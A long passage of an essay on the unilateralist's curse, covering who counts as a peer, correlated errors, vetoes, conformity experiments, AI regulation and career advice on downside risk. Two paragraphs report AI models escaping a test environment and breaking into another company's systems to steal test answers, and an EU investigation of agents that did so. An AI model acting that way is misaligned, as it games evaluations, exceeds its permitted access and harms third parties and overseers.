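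A sceptic who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy pointed out that the authors had asked for criticism and received it, and found it inconceivable that Cremer's institute would lose its grants over a single paper. Others asked whether the hostility had more to do with Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of the movement who had co-written an early draft with Kemp. Cremer answered that the people whose reactions she described had not known about that draft. She said that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres mainly because they wanted a different tone and content, although they had also considered how readers would react to Torres's name.

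Neither the paper nor Cremer's account of its reception mentions the unilateralist's curse. The reviewers she describes were worried about money and about offending people, and Rubi was worried about the spread of harmful ideas. These concerns are related to the curse, but the episode is better evidence for the pressures on Hornbein's list than for misuse of the curse. The evidence also comes mainly from the authors' own account of private conversations. The funders' reassurances do not refute that account. Cremer said that senior colleagues had tried to guess what funders wanted, not that a funder had threatened her, and people can enforce a funder's supposed wishes without the funder knowing.

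The unilateralist's curse would have been a poor reason to stop the paper in any case. Critics could answer the paper in public, as they did within days, and the main harm the reviewers reportedly feared was to the field's funding. Someone judging whether a paper serves the common good should not count a fear about funding as an independent judgement that it doesn't.

The argument continued despite the promises. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, Cremer wrote under the name CarlaZoeC that MacAskill was not solely to blame. But she was annoyed that he had admitted only then that he had been wrong to give safeguards a low priority. A 2023 forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, said that funders' offers were hard to trust because few deep critiques seemed to get money and grant-makers tended to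 share backgrounds and opinions. It also repeated Cremer and Kemp's story and said people had heard of superiors pressuring staff who criticised prominent figures, but such hearsay is hard to assess. A list of critical projects that had applied for funding, with the decisions and the reasons for them, would be better evidence than either the promises or the suspicions.

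## Who counts as a peer

Anyone who takes the curse seriously has to compare her judgement with other people's, and the result depends on whom she picks. The people who could take the step determine how strong the curse is, but they needn't be the people whose opinions ought to restrain her, and the mathematics doesn't specify who those people are. Two scientists could follow the same principle faithfully and reach opposite decisions because they consulted different colleagues.

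### Able, competent or affected

Bostrom and colleagues discuss who counts as a peer under "moral deference," their name for keeping one's own opinion while letting the group decide. Their default is a real or imagined vote among the people able to take the action. They give reasons to enlarge that group and one reason to shrink it, but leave the question open.

One way to enlarge the peer group is to include everyone who is competent to judge, whether or not they have the means to act. For the airborne HIV variant, that would add epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists who have never worked on a vaccine. This makes statistical sense, because an opinion is useful for its accuracy, and having the right laboratory doesn't make anyone better at judging consequences. But somebody has to decide how much competence is enough, and in a young field that is usually the people who already hold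 the senior posts.

Another option is to include everyone the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could act, two of whom think it best to do so. Almost all of the millions of other people affected think the step would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might then be morally preferable to ask the millions. The curse isn't really the problem in this example, because two of the three agents agree and no lone optimist is deciding. The millions have a claim because they would live with the consequences, even if all three agents were superb judges. Someone who wants the public to have a vote therefore needs a moral premise about consent as well as the statistical argument.

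Bostrom and colleagues also notice that people's opinions can affect whether they are able to act. Some people could have acquired the means to take a step but decided early on that it was a bad idea and went into other work. A vote among those able to act leaves them out, which skews the result towards action. In the model, suppose 100 people each estimate the value of a technology whose true value is −1, with the same errors as before. About 16 will think it worthwhile. If those 16 build up the expertise and the other 84 do something else, a later vote among those able to act will be unanimously in favour. If five people picked at random from the original 100 voted instead, a majority would approve it only about 3% of the time.

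Real fields sort people less thoroughly. Some people join AI companies for the money or the research, and others join because they are worried about AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads work on stress-testing alignment (whether a model has the aims its makers intended). Sorting also works in the other direction, since someone who decides that fears about AI are overblown has little reason to become an AI safety researcher. A vote among safety researchers therefore probably leans towards restraint.

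The argument for a smaller group is about fairness. Suppose five nations are able to alter the climate, and four agree to vote on whether to do it and to accept the result. The fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead regardless of the result. Bostrom and colleagues think the four might reasonably exclude it, since it would influence their decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. Exclusion would also give nations a reason to commit to accepting the result. But the fifth nation's scientists may be as good as anyone's, and the four would lose evidence if they also refused to listen to them. The rule is also easy to abuse. If a critic says in advance that she will publish regardless of what a committee decides, the committee can exclude her for that reason and then announce that its decision was unanimous.

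### One decision, three electorates

Suppose an AI company is ready to let its systems do most of the design work on their successors. Its leaders think this will do more good than harm, and a few rivals could take the same step. The leaders want to know whether their peers would approve.

They might start with the staff of the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of these staff had signed by late July, warned that automated research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy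 Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

These people would probably have let the company go ahead, while wishing somebody would build a brake. The signatories were presumably more worried than colleagues who didn't sign, so a ballot of all staff might have been even more permissive. But 267 of the 1,134 people on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted withheld their names, and some staff may hold opinions they would express only in a secret ballot.

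The mood among these companies' leaders soon changed. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Their statements don't show what their staff think, however, and a person can want the whole industry to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. The July statement mentioned the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally.

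If the voters were AI safety researchers and their funders, the company would probably lose, though the evidence is thinner. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Safety specialists would presumably be at least as worried as this mixed group, and funders are usually convinced of a danger before they spend money on it. But people who name a risk wouldn't necessarily vote to stop, and the interviewees disagreed about what kind of governance would be appropriate.

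Widening this electorate to AI researchers in general makes the result harder to predict. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 and asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend exactly, but a company that found no majority for slowing down in 2023 could not count on finding none now.

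AI researchers in general do not think like safety researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% prioritized existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

The American public would be stricter than the company's staff. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February, with 16% unsure. These polls asked about the general pace of AI, so they are only a rough guide to how people would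 vote on one company's plan. They also covered only Americans, although the plan could affect everyone.

Even with the electorate fixed, the result depends heavily on the question. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters reported by Common Dreams, 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. Yet according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever they were an option, and preferred them to no regulation by 78% to 14%. The company might go ahead after meeting such standards if voters could choose them, but it would probably have to stop if they could only vote for or against a pause.

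In July 2026, the company could truthfully have said that colleagues across the industry weren't asking for a pause, and its critics that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Each side could have done this by choosing its peers after finding out what they thought. An appeal to peers is more convincing from someone who chose them before knowing their answer and would have accepted the opposite one.

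### When peers make the same mistakes

Counting heads overstates the evidence if the heads contain the same errors. Suppose each of n advisers makes an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and any two advisers' errors have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error in the advisers' average estimate then has variance

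σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m fully independent advisers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would be as informative as the real group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent advisers. Adding more people like them hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here. Two equally good advisers with unrelated errors would be worth more than a thousand advisers whose errors correlate this strongly.

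The formula concerns correlated errors, not correlated opinions. Ten doctors who agree that smoking causes cancer do so because the evidence is good, so their agreement isn't suspicious. Agreement is a problem when one mistake would mislead all ten, because they had the same teacher, rely on the same data or work for the same employer.

Correlation between people's errors weakens both the curse and the group's authority. The figures below are for ten people considering a step worth −1, with the same normally distributed errors as before.

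| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent advisers | Chance that someone takes the harmful step | Chance that the group's average favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 82% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 54% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 37% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

When people make similar errors, a group is less likely to include someone who greatly overestimates the value of a harmful step, so the step goes ahead less often when each person acts on her own judgement. But the group's combined judgement also becomes much less reliable. When the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average of all ten estimates is wrong nearly as often as a single person's.

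A researcher's colleagues may tell her that nine of them have looked at her plan and all nine think it dangerous. If the nine learned the subject from the same few people, their views together should count for little more than one. She still can't dismiss them, because even one adviser as good as she is counts for as much as she does. But suppose ten people whose errors correlate at 0.8 oppose a step, and an eleventh, as accurate as each of them but with unrelated errors, favours it. A majority vote gives the eleventh one vote in eleven, while the most accurate weighted average gives her estimate 45% of the weight.

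The commenter on Hornbein's post who imagined a majority following one guru was making the same point. In the formula, that majority counts as roughly one adviser. The commenter also mentions a technique that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls extremizing. If forecasters who don't usually track one another reach the same answer, their agreement is a reason to become even more confident in it.

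*Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* applies the idea to organisations. Groups of voters who have adopted a shared framework are easier to manage, but they lose the collective intelligence that the theorem predicts. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still do better than its average member if the correlation between votes is low enough, and he took this as an argument for free speech. If he is right, a group that discourages dissent gives others less reason to defer to its verdict.

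The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. It is hard to measure how far experts' errors correlate on a question like the danger of automated AI research, because nobody yet knows the right answer. The surveys do offer some hints. Field and colleagues found that academic researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI than researchers at frontier companies. A panel drawn from both groups would probably be more informative than a larger one drawn from either alone. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public assessed and ranked risks in similar ways, though the team had expected their opinions to differ markedly. Agreement between such different groups would be good evidence if they had reached it separately, but both may have been reading the same news. Errors are likely to be more correlated among people who rely on the same few thinkers, as some effective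 altruists do.

### Experts and equals

The calculation so far assumes that all advisers are equally accurate. When they aren't, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best average weights each person by one over the variance of their error. An expert whose typical error is half a layperson's therefore gets four times a layperson's weight, so five laypeople together would outweigh her. But if the laypeople's errors correlate at 0.5, the average opinion of a million of them is only about half as informative as hers. The public's size strengthens its moral claim to a say much more than it strengthens the case that the public is right.

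Better-informed voters may be less permissive. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants limits on advanced AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI in a survey. Just under half accurately assessed AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer accurately assessed its ability to avoid being shut down. High scorers were more likely than others to regard the risks as a good reason not to develop very advanced AI. The institute wrote the test, so its idea of an accurate answer may have influenced this result.

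Confidence is a poor guide to expertise among specialists. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey of AI researchers that found more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. Someone who chose advisers for how sure they sounded might pick the wrong ones.

Philosophers call someone an epistemic peer if their judgement on a question is as good as your own. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), counts someone as your peer about a claim if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken, supposing you disagree. These definitions can give different answers. An outsider who hasn't seen a company's data is not a peer of its staff on Kelly's definition, but she might be on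 Elga's if the staff's stake in the product biases them enough to cancel out the advantage of having seen the data.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen describes two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in her friend's answer as in her own. Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. Kelly objects that if one friend reasoned correctly and the other made a mistake, their beliefs are not equally justified, even though neither can tell who was wrong. In later work he accepts that peers' opinions are evidence too, and that the agreement of enough independent peers can outweigh nearly all of a person's other evidence.

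On Kelly's view, a researcher who really has found the flaw in her colleagues' reasoning can keep believing that her plan is good and still decline to carry it out alone. On the equal weight view, she would have to revise that belief as well.

On Elga's view, people need to give each other's opinions much less weight when they disagree about many things at once. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about most of the questions connected with it. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about a whole range of related matters, so she needn't treat her as a peer. A company researcher and a safety researcher who disagree about one training run may also disagree about how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control and what rivals will do. Each could then decide, by the same reasoning, that the other is a worse judge.

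Christensen tries to prevent some of this by requiring people to assess an opponent's reliability without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. That works for a restaurant bill, but when two people disagree about the future of AI, it is hard to say where the disputed question ends. If they may take their other disagreements into account, they will mostly find peers among people who already think as they do, who are also the most likely to share their mistakes.

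Kelly also imagines a tyrant who has killed everyone who would have disagreed with some opinion. The survivors all hold it, but their unanimity is no evidence of whether it is true. Hiring, funding and people's own career choices can produce a similar unanimity.

### The case for a small group

A vote among the people able to act has practical advantages despite its skew. Bostrom and colleagues point out that these people are often relatively easy to identify, whereas nobody has a list of everyone competent to judge a step or everyone it would affect. A clear boundary also makes it harder to choose voters for their opinions. It helps less when only one body can act, as may be true of a field's dominant funder. That funder would have to look for peers outside that group, if it has any.

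Insiders also know more about their models, though not always about what the models have done. In July 2026, Nolan reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Outsiders could not have advised OpenAI on how to test a model they had never heard of. But for several days Hugging Face knew more than OpenAI about the break-in. It had detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement, before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

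A small group can also keep a secret, which is the best reason to keep the group small when the information itself is dangerous. The scientists with the airborne HIV variant, for example, couldn't consult the public. But organisations also like secrecy when disclosure would merely embarrass them, and outsiders can't tell which kind of secret it is unless someone shows them.

An organisation can give a few outsiders access without informing everyone. According to *Who Can Say No?*, in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Such evaluators could be well informed and discreet without having helped to build the system. They would be most useful if somebody other than the company chose them, since evaluators who share its assumptions or depend on its goodwill are likely to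 repeat its errors. But access would not give them a vote, so the company could listen to every objection they raised and still go ahead.

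## When caution corrects a bias and when it adds to one

An AI company could let its outside evaluators vote on its plans. But if any one evaluator could block a plan, the most pessimistic evaluator would decide for everyone. More caution helps a group when its most optimistic member decides, but harms it when its most pessimistic member decides or when its members already hold back too much.

### When one refusal is enough

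Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the veto case with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr has to stay. Snorri Sturluson, who wrote the story down in the thirteenth century, adds that people took her for the trickster Loki in disguise. If so, the myth still shows how one refusal can block everyone else, but Loki refuses out of malice, while the curse concerns people who refuse by honest mistake.

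Bostrom and colleagues' real example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution unless it is purely procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often vetoed applications for UN membership. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but countries usually defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, the United States vetoed a condemnation of Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Even if all five members were sincere, the Council would reject too many good resolutions.

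The arithmetic is the same as before with the signs reversed. Suppose five agents must all approve a project worth +1, and their errors follow the same normal distribution as in the earlier examples. Each approves with a probability of about 84%, so all five approve with a probability of 0.841^5, or 42%. The project therefore fails about 58% of the time, exactly as often as a project worth −1 goes ahead when any one of the five can act alone. With N agents and symmetric errors, the chance that a good project fails is

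P = 1 − F(V*)^N

Giving each of five people a veto protects almost perfectly against bad projects. A project worth −1 gets through only if all five overrate it enough to approve it, which happens about 0.01% of the time. A veto therefore makes sense when approving a bad project would be far worse than rejecting a good one.

Anyone with a veto should suppose that they are the most pessimistic member of the group, and block the project only if it still looks harmful on that assumption. This matters more when a refusal is final, as it is when a project has only one possible funder. If one journal rejects a paper, the researcher can try others, and if she can try enough of them, she needs only one optimistic editor, which brings back the original curse.

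Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied this argument to censorship. A heckler's veto usually means silencing a speaker by objecting loudly, but Davis uses the phrase for any one person's power to stop another from publishing. The post followed a LessWrong argument about an article on the credibility of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Davis suspected that people sometimes cited the curse to justify censorship when they really wanted to protect some group's power, but also wondered whether this suspicion was paranoia. A member of a reviewing board who blocks a post that all the other reviewers think is fine is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes something the rest of a forum thinks harmful.

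Davis is right about the board, but the board can solve the problem by majority vote. If three reviewers make the usual errors and any of them can block a post, they lose about 40% of posts worth +1 and let through 0.4% of posts worth −1. If they decide by majority, both figures are about 7%. When good and bad posts are equally common, the individual veto is better only if publishing a bad post does more than about five times as much damage as losing a good one. That ratio is plausible for instructions for making a weapon but unlikely for most criticism of a public agency.

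Davis also suggests that a forum's own voting system could be an adequate check. If one user wrongly thinks it would be good to publish somebody's home address, other users will vote the post down until few people see it. If most users approve of a harmful post, the community as a whole has misjudged it, which is a different problem from the curse. Voting works for posts that do more harm as more people read them, but it works badly for a home address, because some people will read it before it is voted down, and for technical dangers that only experts would notice. Explaining such a danger to voters may also make it worse.

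### Correcting twice

Each remedy for the curse assumes that people are otherwise acting on their unadjusted judgement. Using two at once can therefore do more harm than using neither, and a group can easily combine remedies by accident.

Suppose five colleagues put a plan worth +1 to a majority vote. They would normally approve it about 97% of the time. Now suppose one of them reminds the others about the curse before the vote, and each decides to vote yes only if her estimate is above 1, which is roughly the right threshold for people who can't consult one another. Each estimate exceeds 1 only half the time, so the chance of approval falls to 50%.

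The extra caution reduces the chance that the group approves a plan worth −1 from about 3% to about 0.01%, but it also lowers the chance that the group approves a good plan by 47 percentage points. If good and bad plans are equally common, this is worthwhile only if wrongly approving a plan is at least about 15 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. The vote had already stopped the most optimistic person from deciding for everyone, so the higher threshold did not correct any remaining unilateralist's curse.

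### Pressure that already exists

Fear of disapproval can unintentionally correct for the unilateralist's curse before anyone deliberately does so. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle can then do harm, and the model gives some idea of how much. The figures below are for five people who can each act alone and do so only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds a certain threshold.

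| Threshold | Chance that a harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good step (V* = +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 11% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 42% |

If fear has already raised everyone's threshold to 1, the group is about as cautious as it should be. If someone then persuades its members to raise the threshold to 2 because of the curse, the chance of missing a good step rises from 3% to 42%.

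Suppose, as in the middle of the table, that fear has raised the threshold only to 0.5. The curse is still stronger than the fear, so Bostrom and colleagues would want these people to follow their principle. If both kinds of error are equally bad, adding 1 to the threshold would improve matters, but adding only 0.5 would be better still. A careful agent would therefore subtract what fear has already added from the correction, but somebody who knows the principle only as a warning against acting alone probably won't.

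In the blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, Zach Freitas-Groff suggests that people may already be following the principle without knowing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that conformity leads groups into terrible decisions, whereas Bostrom and colleagues conclude that rational individuals should conform more. Freitas-Groff points out that an instinct to conform that looks excessive in a person deliberating alone might be about right in a unilateralist situation. If so, deliberately following the principle as well would push people past the best level of conformity, though he admits that this level is hard to know.

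Even if instinct produced the right amount of caution, it might restrain the wrong people. A threshold stops people who only mildly favour a step and lets the very confident go ahead, whereas fear of losing a job may stop both. If that fear stopped people at random, however strongly they favoured the step, it would have to stop about six in seven of those in favour to reduce the chance of the harmful step to 11%. The group would then miss the good step 53% of the time, compared with 3% under the threshold. Very confident people are probably harder to frighten, so the real rate should lie between these figures. But a field in which few people act alone may still be losing many more good projects than the principle would require.

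### Evidence from experiments

Asch's experiments are the usual evidence that people already conform. He put each subject in a room with six to eight people who were secretly working for him and asked everyone which of three lines matched another in length. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, his 123 subjects also answered wrongly about 37% of the time. *Culture and conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found an average rate of 29%, or 25% in the closest copies of Asch's procedure. Group pressure raised the number of errors by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology. In the American studies, conformity had declined since the 1950s. It was also lower when the majority came from outside the subject's own group, and higher when the lines were harder to tell apart.

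That effect size can't be used directly in the curse model. It measures how much subjects' errors increased relative to how much subjects differed from one another, whereas the thresholds in the table depend on how far people misjudge the value of a step.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people on a Swiss university campus and found an error rate of 33%. Paying subjects one franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%. They also asked about politics, which is closer to the disputes in which people cite the curse. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The average difference across five such questions was 38 percentage points. But the subjects were students among strangers, and they may not have thought much about these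 questions before.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present such findings, points out that about 68% of the answers in Asch's critical trials were independent and that a notable minority of subjects never conformed. Some of those who did may have doubted their own eyes. Independence matters for the curse because one person who resists the pressure is enough to take a harmful step. If fear stopped a random third of those who wanted to act, the chance that at least one of five people takes a step worth −1 would fall only from 58% to 43%. Conformity at about the level Asch found would therefore weaken the curse without cancelling it. People with jobs or grants at stake may conform more than Asch's subjects, who had neither to lose.

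Research on advice suggests the opposite. In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees somebody else's and can then revise her own. If the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, she should move halfway towards the other estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 37% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when they knew nothing in particular about the adviser's quality, and 48% when the adviser seemed good.

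*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) examined 13 experiments in which players guessed a hidden fact from a private clue and other players' guesses. A player should abandon her clue once it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against it were worse than two to one. A later analysis of a larger dataset found the same bias, but smaller.

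Ignorance about the adviser doesn't fully explain this stubbornness. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way dots were moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgement even after being told how accurate they and the adviser were. They missed out on the most when the adviser was especially good.

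People may therefore give too little weight to a group's information while yielding too much to its pressure. Most of the advice experiments were anonymous, while Asch's subjects answered aloud among people who disagreed with them. This contrast is imperfect, because Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between American studies where the majority would hear subjects' answers and those where it wouldn't. Still, a researcher could plausibly both underrate her colleagues' objections to her plan and fear contradicting them in a meeting. A warning about the curse might improve her judgement of the plan, but it would also add to her fear. Asking colleagues to write down their opinions before anyone hears the others' would help with both problems.

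Averages also hide large differences between people. In an experiment reported in *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), participants chose between getting a fresh private clue and seeing others' guesses from the previous round. The others' guesses were more useful if the hidden answer rarely changed. About 63% of participants usually made the better choice. Another 19% nearly always took the private clue, and 17% nearly always looked at the others' guesses.

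If 19% of people are lone wolves of this kind, a random group of ten will include at least one about 88% of the time. So a group can be timid on average and still suffer from the curse. A general appeal for restraint won't necessarily help, because it will probably influence people who already defer more than it influences the person who was going to act anyway.

Freitas-Groff's suggestion is also weak as a general rule. The economists Koch and Penczynski call the winner's curse one of the most robust findings in auction research, both in the field and in the laboratory, so instinct evidently doesn't protect bidders from it. Lewis and colleagues likewise found that people who shared a goal acted alone too often. Freitas-Groff's idea is more plausible where colleagues can punish someone for acting, as they can in a small field that depends on a few employers and funders.

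### Where institutions already restrain people

Armstrong accepts the argument of Bostrom and colleagues, which he says "has the advantage of being true", but asks where anybody needs it. His example is releasing sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, which he thinks most cities could afford. In the model, some city would almost certainly do it, but he thinks it very unlikely that a city would actually do so over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries deal with such problems through long and tedious negotiations. These negotiations make governments share information and compare estimates, even if nobody involved has heard of the curse. Armstrong relates this to Edmund Burke's view that traditions contain collective wisdom, but his argument requires only that institutions adapt to problems they have met before.

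Some institutions rely on individuals to be too optimistic. Armstrong imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should almost certainly send it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find such dangers. Each stage can stop the drug, much like a veto. Suppose a drug worth +1 must pass her judgement and then four reviews with the usual errors. It survives 42% of the time if she accepts any positive estimate, but only 25% if she requires an estimate above 1. Real trials collect new evidence and should do better than this, so she has even less reason to be strict at the start.

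Entrepreneurs are a similar case. The curse gives a founder good reason to think her idea will probably fail, but Armstrong thinks a market economy benefits when many people try ideas that most others consider worthless. This view is easiest to accept when a failure hurts mainly the founder and her investors.

He makes three exceptions. The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extreme disaster. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to have learned from them. With so little data, people's estimates depend on their models and differ widely, which strengthens the curse. When critics challenged experiments that modified flu viruses, the scientists tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods that were suited to ordinary laboratory hazards.

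His second exception is any area with weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s could not catch the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer should have been more careful. Companies today have the same responsibility if they know that corruption or industry influence has made their regulator ineffective.

New technologies are the third, since governments seldom regulate them well in advance. Armstrong is most concerned about large technology companies, which can give a product to so many people at once that it becomes too popular to regulate away, even if it badly harms a large group. A small company has less reason to worry, because regulators can more easily deal with its product afterwards. On this view, the duty of restraint grows with an organisation's power, so the argument applies most strongly to incumbents.

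Commenters on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* disagreed about how much new technology changes the historical balance. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some inventions now could decide humanity's future. Another replied that people in every age could have claimed that theirs was different, and mentioned the printing press. A third objected that a printed text has no effect without a willing audience. The distinction is useful because a technology that needs many people's cooperation already has a check on it, however new it is.

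In 2016, Armstrong wrote that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would belong to all three categories. AI is still a new technology with a risk of extreme harm, but the European Union has since begun to regulate it. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to request information and access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and may use the stronger powers if the discussions are not enough.

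The first serious test concerns AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law applied, and some argued that its research exemption covered the tests in which the break-ins happened. Formal investigations could begin as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

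These powers make AI less of an exception than it was, but they differ from the drug approvals that Armstrong's malaria researcher can rely on. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can order changes once it has identified a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. But a drug company must satisfy regulators before it sells anything. A recall can't undo a break-in or retrieve a model that people have already copied.

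Fines are also poorly suited to this problem. They deter a company that expects to do harm and hopes to profit from it. The unilateralist in the model believes her step will do good, so she doesn't expect a penalty for bad results and may not be deterred by one. A rule requiring someone else's approval would restrain her.

Armstrong's reasons for caution therefore still apply to an AI company deciding whether to run a dangerous test or build a much more capable system. They apply much less to a researcher who wants to publish criticism of that company, because her article is unlikely to cause an extreme disaster, other people can answer it, and worry about her next job may already have made her cautious.

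## Downside-risk warnings in career advice and grant-making

A researcher worried about her next job may have learned about the unilateralist's curse from a careers guide. 80,000 Hours, an organisation within effective altruism, advises people on how to do good with their careers. In October 2018 it published an article by Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel about downside risk, the chance that a well-meant project leaves things worse than if nobody had tried it. In the announcement, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018), the staff admitted that the large, neglected problems they encourage people to work on are also the ones where a careless newcomer can do the most damage.

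### What 80,000 Hours tells its readers

The current version of 80,000 Hours' article covers much more than the curse, which it discusses under mistakes caused by inexperience and poor judgement. It also warns that people can damage their field's reputation, draw money and staff away from better projects, commit a field to a poor strategy, discourage others from starting something similar, or make it harder for groups to cooperate. 80,000 Hours thinks all these dangers are greatest in "fragile fields", which are new, have no expert consensus and give people little feedback on whether they are succeeding. It regards global health as relatively safe, and AI policy and strategy as possibly the riskiest area it recommends.

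The article gives two different rules for avoiding the curse. When explaining the problem, 80,000 Hours tells readers to hold back if most people in their field would disagree with them. In its later practical advice, it tells them to consult informed people about a project and drop it if "a significant minority" expects it to do significant harm.

Suppose a reader asks ten people about a project worth +1, and their errors follow the same normal distribution as before. A majority will think the project harmful only about 0.2% of the time, but at least three will think so about 20% of the time. Giving up when three people object stops almost every project worth −1, but giving up only when a majority objects already stops about 99% of them. If good and bad projects are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if wrongly going ahead is at least 16 times as bad as wrongly giving up.

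80,000 Hours tells readers to distinguish people who think a project is harmful from people who merely think it is useless. This distinction helps a great deal. If an objection counts only when the objector's estimate is below −0.5, three or more of the ten will object to the good project 2.5% of the time, and they will still stop about 99.8% of projects worth −1. But a nervous reader who treats every lukewarm response as a warning loses this benefit.

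Other parts of the advice make newcomers depend heavily on people already in the field. 80,000 Hours suggests starting at an established organisation, learning what the established players think, and generally working in an area for at least one to three years before leading riskier or independent projects. It says that people who can't find training or contacts may do better to stick to safer problems, and that those who already have the skills and the network should probably take on the risky projects.

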